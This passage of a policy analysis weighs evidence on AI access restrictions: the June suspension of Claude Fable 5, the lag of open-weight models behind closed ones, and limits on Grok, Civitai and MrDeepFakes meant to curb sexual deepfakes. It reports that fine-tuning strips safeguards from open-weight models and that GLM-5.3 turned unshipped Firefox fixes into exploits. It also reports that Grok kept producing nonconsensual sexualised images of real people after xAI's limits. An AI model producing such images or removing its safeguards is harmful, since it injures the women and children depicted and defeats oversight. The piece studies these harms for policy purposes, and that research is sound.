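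Usage data provide a better test. The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported the same percentage in February, over three months before the directive.

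Other counts are lower. A second-quarter market report by the company Digital Applied (2026) put Chinese providers at over 45% of all OpenRouter traffic, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) put them at over 50% in June. Some of these figures seem to cover all models and others only the most popular, so they don't establish that the share fell and then recovered. The February figure still shows that most of the growth came before 12 June. Sacra attributes the growth mainly to price, as developers move easier tasks to cheaper models.

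Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic shrank in late June while GLM's grew, which fits the claim but has simpler explanations. Switching off Fable 5 automatically removed its traffic, and developers often try a cheap new model when it comes out. Z.ai, which makes GLM, was also a minor part of the Chinese total. By Sacra's figures, it handled about 570 billion tokens a day, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's 3 trillion.

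Token counts are also weak evidence of which work moved. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of the money spent there. Its customers could send simple tasks to GLM and keep the difficult ones on Claude with little loss. The easiest substitute for Fable 5 was probably Opus 4.8, which required no new supplier. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was less help because the company was initially releasing it only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request.

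To measure the effect of the directive, researchers would need records for individual accounts. They could check where people who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June sent their requests during the shutdown, and whether they came back in July. Similar accounts that never tried Fable 5 would show how many people were moving to GLM anyway.

Graylin and Rosenwasser may be right about the longer run, which eighteen days of traffic cannot show. A company that stayed with Claude in June might still sign a contract with a second supplier, or a government might fund a model it can run itself.

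### The cost to legitimate users

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. The shutdown was more disruptive for companies that had already connected Fable 5 to their own software. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that such a company's service could be interrupted even if all its employees were American. Some systems automatically adopt the newest model, so a company might not know it was using Fable 5 until the model stopped working.

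Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. The American organisations on the government's list went without it for two weeks. Foreign partners in Glasswing waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access on 30 June.

A ban on foreign nationals shuts out fewer engineers at American AI laboratories than Graylin and Rosenwasser argue. They say most are shut out, because up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. But the legal definition of a foreign national leaves out citizens and lawful residents, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, and many people born abroad are one or the other. Even so, losing a smaller share of its engineers could slow a developer's work on the safeguards that the government wanted it to improve.

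### Could an 18-day interruption reveal anything about harm?

Like the cuts in drug supply that researchers have studied, the shutdown had a clear start and end. But methamphetamine users had depended on the drug for years before it became scarce in 1995. Few offenders could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and they had other models to use. So even if the number of attacks stayed the same in late June, it would not show that Fable 5 was harmless or that restrictions never work.

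Attack counts also vary too much to reveal a small effect. If security firms normally recorded 1,000 serious attacks in 18 days (an invented figure), and attacks happened independently at a steady rate, two successive counts would typically differ by about 45 by chance. Researchers would want a difference of nearly 90, or 9%, before ruling out chance. Real attacks often come in waves, so the true threshold would be higher. If offenders used Fable 5 in only 1% of attacks, the counts would not show the effect of its withdrawal.

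Researchers would also need to know when each intrusion began, because an offender might find a flaw on 11 June and use it in July, and the victim might not notice until autumn. They would have no unaffected country for comparison, because Anthropic cut off access worldwide. Italy's ban is better suited to such a comparison because other countries kept access, but it involved a much weaker model.

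Anthropic's records might be more informative than attack counts. Its 30-day record of user traffic covers Fable as well as Mythos, according to CyberScoop. The company could publish how many accounts it banned and how many dangerous requests it blocked in the three days before the shutdown and in the weeks after it. The two periods would have to be compared carefully, because the filter changed in between and a stricter filter blocks more requests even if users' intentions stay the same.

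The most useful evidence would be what suspicious users did next. Anthropic could check whether accounts it had flagged on Fable 5 tried the same thing on Opus 4.8. With help from OpenAI and other providers, it might be able to follow some of them to other hosted models, but it could not follow people who downloaded an open-weight model. Recorded Future's *The Shift* notes that these models run without central monitoring, and that weaker models can still be effective for attackers. A fall in misuse on hosted models could therefore mean either that offenders had given up or that they had moved to models whose use nobody was monitoring.

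The effect on defenders may be easier to measure, since some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did. Researchers could compare how many flaws each group found and fixed per week during the gap. The government chose which organisations regained access first, partly because they ran critical infrastructure, so the comparison would need each organisation's own record from before 12 June as a baseline.

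## Restricting the publication of model weights

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, because downloaded copies keep working. A restriction on weights therefore has to take effect before publication. Most of the evidence comes from developers that chose to keep their weights private, because the US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What a developer loses on publication

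The developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, improve the safeguards or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's closed-weight model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would keep working and their owners might never hear about the correction.

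Safeguards also become unreliable once weights are published. A filter that checks requests and answers is separate software, so someone who runs the model privately can leave it out. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

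Running and altering the largest models still takes expertise and a lot of computing power. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of these models to be limited mainly to well-resourced groups. But they add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone to download. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself.

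Hosted models have some of the same weaknesses. Several providers let customers train hosted models further, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, concludes that restricting weights does not address the more basic problem. Toh and Jain answer that a provider can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, which nobody can do to a person with a private copy. That seems right, as long as the provider monitors for such attacks.

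A developer cannot take back a model's weights once they are published, which is a reason to wait when the risks are unclear. But waiting also delays the benefits of open weights. With an open-weight model, a hospital can keep patient data on its own computers, and researchers can study the model's inner workings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. People who run their own copy also don't have to worry about a shutdown like the one in June.

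### How long withholding lasts

A developer that keeps its weights private can deny people a capability only until somebody else publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI estimated how long that takes using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that model. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

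"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones, and the index leaves out strong models that closed developers have not released.

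*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated networks, including a company network of about 20 computers, which it estimates an expert would need 20 hours to get through.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A model may also stall in a simulated attack because it fails to keep track of a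 long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the gap between them and the closed models may be slightly smaller than measured. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. These models were also cheaper to run. A full-length simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

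Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the organization's findings, gives a newer figure. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General, average since January 2023 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
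| May 2026 | General, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| July 2026 | Cyber (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in hacking ability may plausibly have widened since July, but the October figure does not establish this because the two organisations used different tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint US and British assessment but fell well short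 of the American models.

On these figures, withholding weights delays people who want a private copy of a model with the same capability by roughly half a year. Someone with only a home computer may wait longer, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year or less. Defenders can use that time to adapt. The lag arose while developers were free to publish weights, so it does not show what a ban on publication would achieve. A ban that all developers obeyed would make the lag longer.

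### How much harm publication adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the risk of misuse they add to that from closed models and older technology, such as web search. They assess it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Establish how serious it already is without open models.
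3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Without an open-weight model, a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus could still search the web or ask a hosted model, though providers try to block such requests. Bengio and colleagues report that three leading developers strengthened the protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Other obstacles include the screening of DNA orders and the difficulty of laboratory work.

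For the fourth step, the best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, who gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks in mid-2025. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

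The trial's results are reassuring about the models tested, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. A rough 95% range for the difference in completion runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, and 6 points would nearly double the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but that estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no benefit. If it were right and applied separately to three tasks in a row, AI users would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). The completion rates show no such increase, but with nine successes in total, one could easily have gone undetected.

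Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, which are considerably better on general tests. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) scores 147 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Kimi K2.6, a model released in April 2026 with weights that anyone can download, scores 152. Its margin of error overlaps with theirs, but it is probably at least as capable as the best hosted models were during the trial. By April 2026, the strongest closed models had reached 159. Higher scores may not mean that current models are much better at helping novices with the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

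The trial also compared AI with the internet, not open-weight models with hosted ones. To measure what publication itself adds, researchers would have to give one group an open-weight model without safeguards and another group a hosted model with them. On the fifth step, defenders could extend screening of DNA orders fairly quickly, but vaccines take much longer. The evidence of added biological risk is therefore weak, but being wrong about that risk would be very harmful.

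One cyber threat comes from attackers who use a security fix to work out how to attack software that hasn't yet been updated. The Firefox browser's code is public, so an attacker can sometimes read a fix before the update reaches users. Skilled people could exploit such gaps long before AI, and the main defence is to deliver updates quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned unshipped fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Such an exploit would require only one click from the victim.

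This is much more direct evidence than the biology trial provides, but the effect of publication depends on the attacker's alternatives. If the only alternative was a specialist who charged $20,000 (an invented figure), publishing the model cut the cost of an exploit by 95%. If a hosted model would have done the same work for $1,000, publication mainly gave the attacker privacy and access that no provider could cut off. Mozilla could respond by shipping fixes sooner or by hiding them until they ship, which is far easier than developing a vaccine. These measures would help less with products whose users take weeks to install updates. The main uncertainty is how many criminals would use such exploits, since Epoch AI's researchers were only running a test.

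At present, publishing model weights seems to add more to the hacking threat than to the biological one. But Tse and colleagues warn that judging each release separately can hide growth in the total risk. If every new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, seven releases nearly double it, even though each developer can truthfully say its own model changed little. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024, would show the total increase.

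There is less evidence about actual crimes. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, which is the clearest case of serious criminal use. For text models, they cite research that found variants trained for malicious tasks, and thousands more whose makers had disabled the safeguards. Those counts do not measure how many crimes people committed with the models, since some users want an unrestricted model to write violent fiction or test their own network. But the lack of recorded cases is not very reassuring, because no provider monitors private copies.

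### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restricting weights could make AI less safe. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use unauthorised tools, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Use would then shift to places where hardly anyone can check it.

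Most of his evidence is about other restrictions. He cites chip smuggling, including a US case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But the survey is about employees breaking their employers' rules, and the tools may well have been hosted ones whose providers could monitor their use.

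Gomes also points to the growth of open-weight models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software lets people run many of them at home. That growth happened while developers were allowed to publish weights, so it cannot be a response to a ban, but it suggests that a ban would come too late for the models already in circulation.

All of this evidence shows that some people find another way to get a restricted product, but none of it measures victims, attacks or losses, so it doesn't establish whether harm moves too. An employee who secretly uses a forbidden chatbot to tidy up a report, for example, hurts no one. To show that harm had moved, a researcher would need evidence such as a fall in fraud that relied on hosted models and a matching rise in fraud that relied on private ones.

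Restricting publication could even make use more visible. Providers already can't monitor people who run open-weight models privately, and if newer weights were unavailable, some of those people would switch to hosted models, where providers can monitor them. Others would keep using older weights or download new ones from a country without the restriction. It is unknown which group would be larger, but the most determined offenders would probably be in the second. Gomes's prediction is more convincing for restrictions on hosted access, which can push people towards private copies.

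Gomes's argument about dependence is stronger because it does not rely on harm moving elsewhere. Few countries have the equipment to train advanced models. He cites research that found cloud data centres open to the public in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A government without these resources can still download a smaller open-weight model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages or laws.

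Without open weights, that government would have to send its data to a foreign provider and risk losing access suddenly, as Fable 5's users did in June. Gomes notes that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years, but a provider can still withdraw a cheap service.

How much a restriction would harm poorer countries depends on which models it covers. If it covered only the few most capable models, these countries would still have the smaller ones, which are often the only ones their computers can run. They would lose more if it covered every model above a fixed level of ability, because small models keep improving and would eventually reach that level. But publishing weights may also harm these countries the most if they cannot patch their software quickly, so openness may not always be in their interest.

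### Testing, filtering and licensing

Testers can look for dangerous abilities before a developer publishes a model, but Toh and Jain point out that someone can later alter the model until the original results no longer apply to it. Tse and colleagues therefore want testers to try to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the altered model can do. OpenAI researchers ran a similar test in 2025, adapting open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst case. Such a test can still miss a technique that somebody discovers after publication.

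Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer uses the results to decide whether and how to release a model. It publishes the weights if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after somebody altered the model. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, it restricts access or releases the model in stages, and if the risk is unacceptable, it suspends the release. The framework is voluntary and leaves much of the judgement to companies that want to publish.

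Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an early example of a staged release. Z.ai says that, because of the danger of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only when it considered its safety evaluations complete. Epoch AI later used the published model to write Firefox exploits. Staging gave some defenders a head start, but it could not keep this ability from attackers once the weights were public.

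The most promising safeguard that lasts after publication is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one of these studies, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. It was also much harder to teach the material to filtered models later than to models whose developers had added safeguards at the end of training.

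The results are mixed, however. Filtering had little effect in a test on gpt-oss, and the cheap method discarded many harmless documents. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge of a whole scientific field than for preventing simple behaviour such as writing abuse. Tse and colleagues add that a user can supply the missing information in a request, and the model may be able to use it.

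Filtering is probably much less useful against hacking, because attackers need the same knowledge that programmers use to find and fix flaws. A model trained without it would be worse at ordinary coding, and few developers would accept that. This is a serious limitation if publication currently adds more to the hacking threat than to the biological one. Filtering may be worth doing mainly because a biological attack could be much worse than a hacking attack.

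Under licensing, a regulator would decide whether a model's weights could be published, rather than its developer. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Anyone could download models for learning, while researchers and businesses would have to identify themselves to use stronger ones. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody could publish the weights of those models. The regulator would assign each model to a tier based on its ability, how independently it acts, the field it is meant for and the evidence of its safety. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply.

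A simpler test would be the amount of computing used for training, but used alone it can miss capable models. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about twice that amount. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took only a little over half the threshold but scores more than 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the index.

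The greater difficulty is that a licence binds only developers within the regulator's reach. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro are all Chinese. If the United States alone required licences, American developers would publish less and offenders could still download these models. Even for closed models, American rules are not strict. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some of them for cyber risk, which does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. An agreement with China would make licensing far more effective. Z.ai's part in writing a risk framework suggests some willingness among Chinese developers, though a voluntary document is much weaker than a law.

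In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because anybody can copy them and US export rules make an exception for published software. Better chokepoints are presumably things that remain scarce, such as unpublished weights and the chips needed to run a very large model for many users. Controls on these would not stop a person who has already downloaded a model that runs on a single computer.

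In the United States, a licensing system might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. American courts already require such protections when the government reviews speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and must go to court to prove that a refusal is justified.

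Applied to weights, these safeguards would stop an official from blocking a model indefinitely without giving a reason, as Lutnick did with Fable 5 in his first letter. They would also make it harder to refuse a licence when the evidence is as uncertain as it is for biology, and the government might have to reveal dangerous details to prove its case. The deadline would matter more than it did for films, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only about half a year. If a review took that long, a developer in another country might publish an equivalent model before the court ruled.

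## Image generators and sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual situations without their consent. They allow a more direct test of access restrictions than hacking or biological weapons do, partly because the harm is common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. The victims are identifiable people, nearly all of them women and girls, who face humiliation, harassment and sometimes extortion. Offenders use both hosted services and open-weight models, so researchers can compare limits that a provider enforces with limits that leave working copies on people's computers.

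Most of the evidence consists of counts of images, posts and files. These reflect harm more directly than counts of chips do, but one picture shared around a school may hurt its victim more than a thousand that nobody else sees.

### Grok's limits in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an account on his social network, X. Anyone could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the account with requests to undress people in other users' photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and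 checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of all the images were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its count was broader because it included men and children and treated underwear and swimwear as sexual. The group also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 found in a random sample of 20,000 images. Sampling error alone means the number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

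On 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it said the account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing for any user. It also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal (Thubron, 2026, *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*).

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, compares the images Grok produced on X before and after the paywall. In the last week of December, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

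If verified users had kept using Grok at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut its output on X by 78%. Combined with a drop from 53% to 10% in the share of images showing minimal attire, that would have reduced the number of such images by about 96%. Some people probably subscribed to keep the feature, so the true drop may have been smaller, but it was almost certainly large.

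It is less clear how much of the decline the limits caused. The craze started with a joke and would probably have faded anyway, and there is no similar service without limits for comparison. The share of revealing images also fell before X announced its block on them. Either xAI had already changed the system, or users had begun to ask for other things.

The obvious substitute for Grok on X was Grok's own app and website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still made pictures without a subscription, and AI Forensics found that Grok produced far more explicit material there than on X. After the limits, nine Reuters journalists asked Grok to sexualise photos of themselves and their colleagues, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in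 the second, according to Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images*, though the drop could be due to chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta consistently refused.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website in June. The deepfakes disappeared after WIRED's reporters asked about them. Nobody has published how many people moved from X to the Grok app.

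Even if all of them had moved, the harm would have changed. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts addressing Grok were replies to somebody else, so the altered picture could appear directly under a woman's own post. A picture a man makes in private is still a violation, and he may share it later, but her friends and colleagues are less likely to see it. Deleting images after they are posted is a poor alternative. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X a week after the paywall.

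### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Unlike xAI, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had for years distributed files that users keep. Many of these files are small add-ons that make an open-weight image generator depict a particular person, and users can create them on a home computer.

Hawkins and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. In a closer study of 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 depicted people who work in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 adult film performers and 13 internet personalities. Some models with the tag depicted people who were not famous, including one woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

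These models can also make ordinary portraits, so the totals overstate the supply meant for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but they had a reason to hide a model's purpose because Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people. The purpose of Civitai's paid requests is similarly hard to judge. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that 323 of 4,847 requests were for depictions of real people, mostly female celebrities, and that only 24 of those 323 were in listings the site had rated as adult.

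In May 2025 Civitai banned models and images of real people. It cited payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Its card processor was about to stop serving it, and Civitai's announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), described the ban as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment firms. The ban covered every depiction of a real person, so it also affected people who wanted harmless portraits.

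Some of the supply moved to other sites. Users re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face had previously been a minor source, with 197 of the models in Hawkins and colleagues' closer study, compared with Civitai's 1,884. Other uploaders went to a second model-sharing site, but it soon restricted celebrity models too, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Pressure on payment companies was effective because several hosts depended on them.

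The 5,000 models equal about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The true share was probably lower, since users were adding about 2,400 a month by December 2024. The ban therefore seems to have made these models considerably harder to find. But *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that earlier downloads still work and people can share them privately, as with any published weights. No study has counted the images people made before and after the ban, so the ban's effect on victims is unknown.

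### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was a forum where people posted and commissioned sexual deepfakes, particularly of celebrities. At its peak in 2023 it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. It closed on 5 May 2025 because it had lost a critical service provider, according to a notice on the site (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

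In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums to see where the activity went, naming only 4chan, an anonymous, loosely moderated site. For each forum, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section before the closure. They estimated the effect as the gap that opened between the deepfake section and this control afterwards. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections and ranked the results.

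| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference | Rank among sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | 111 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
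| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law mainly displaced activity instead of reducing it. The study provides good evidence that deepfake activity on these forums did not fall, but weaker evidence that activity was displaced. AI tools were improving throughout 2025, so sections for AI images would probably have grown faster than other pornography even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, before either event. Website B's "AI-generated" tag also covers pictures of people who do not exist, and the two tags more closely tied to real people showed no significant change.

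The size of the increase also suggests that migration was not the only cause. Over its seven years, MrDeepFakes averaged about 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many, so most of its new posts probably had some other cause. Civitai's ban, which came 17 days after the closure, may be one. People who could no longer download a model may have started asking others to make images for them, which would fit the rise in requests on 4chan. The study cannot separate the ban's effect from the effects of the closure and the law.

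### Casual and committed users

Committed offenders already have the software, which is a common objection to all these restrictions, but the Grok episode suggests that they make up only a small part of the potential demand. Tools for sexual deepfakes had existed for years, and Grok could already edit photos before 31 December, yet output rose 14-fold once millions of people had seen how easy it was. Many of these people would presumably never have installed an image model or joined a forum. Their requests look impulsive, like much of the violence that delays in obtaining a gun can prevent, so even a small obstacle may stop them.

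Suppose 1,000 casual users make one image each and ten committed users make 20 each, for a total of 1,200. If every casual user loses access and gives up, while the committed users continue as before, the total falls by 83%, to 200.

However, a committed user can also make images for other people. If 300 of the casual users each ask one of the ten committed users for an image, the total falls by only 58%, to 500. 4chan's request board works this way. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the board and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, which other users then made. People who can't use the software can still get an image there, but they have to post the victim's photo and wait for a stranger to respond.

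The two groups also seem to choose different victims. Committed uploaders on Civitai mostly made models of celebrities. A model of a film star attracts thousands of downloads, whereas very few people are interested in one of a classmate. A few uploaders made a large share of the celebrity models. One user had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

AI Forensics identified public figures in only 6% of the images it sampled on X. Even if all of those images showed minimal attire, they would make up about a ninth of the images that did. Some of the other images may have shown invented people or minor public figures, but Conger and colleagues found many apparently ordinary users among the women pictured. On 4chan, most requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

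Limits on easy hosted tools therefore probably protect mainly private women and girls, while removing models from public sites mainly protects celebrities. Request boards blur this division, because someone with a grudge against a coworker can ask a committed, skilled user to make the deepfake. If closing a site for celebrity deepfakes sends its users to a board with no rules about targets, some of the harm could shift from famous women to private ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not follow individual users, so there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

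### Images of children

The most regular counts of sexual abuse images of children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. Its figures for AI-generated material grew at very different rates in 2025, depending on the unit:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed reports, AI or not | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |
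| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI videos only | 13 | 3,440 | 265-fold |

Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose by 154%, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), but the number of items rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). One report may lead to a single picture or to hundreds, and the number of reports can grow because more people know where to report.

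Both figures count only the material that IWF analysts see and recognise as AI-generated, not everything that is produced. Analysts label an item as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). As generators improve, more fakes will be mistaken for photographs and left out of the count.

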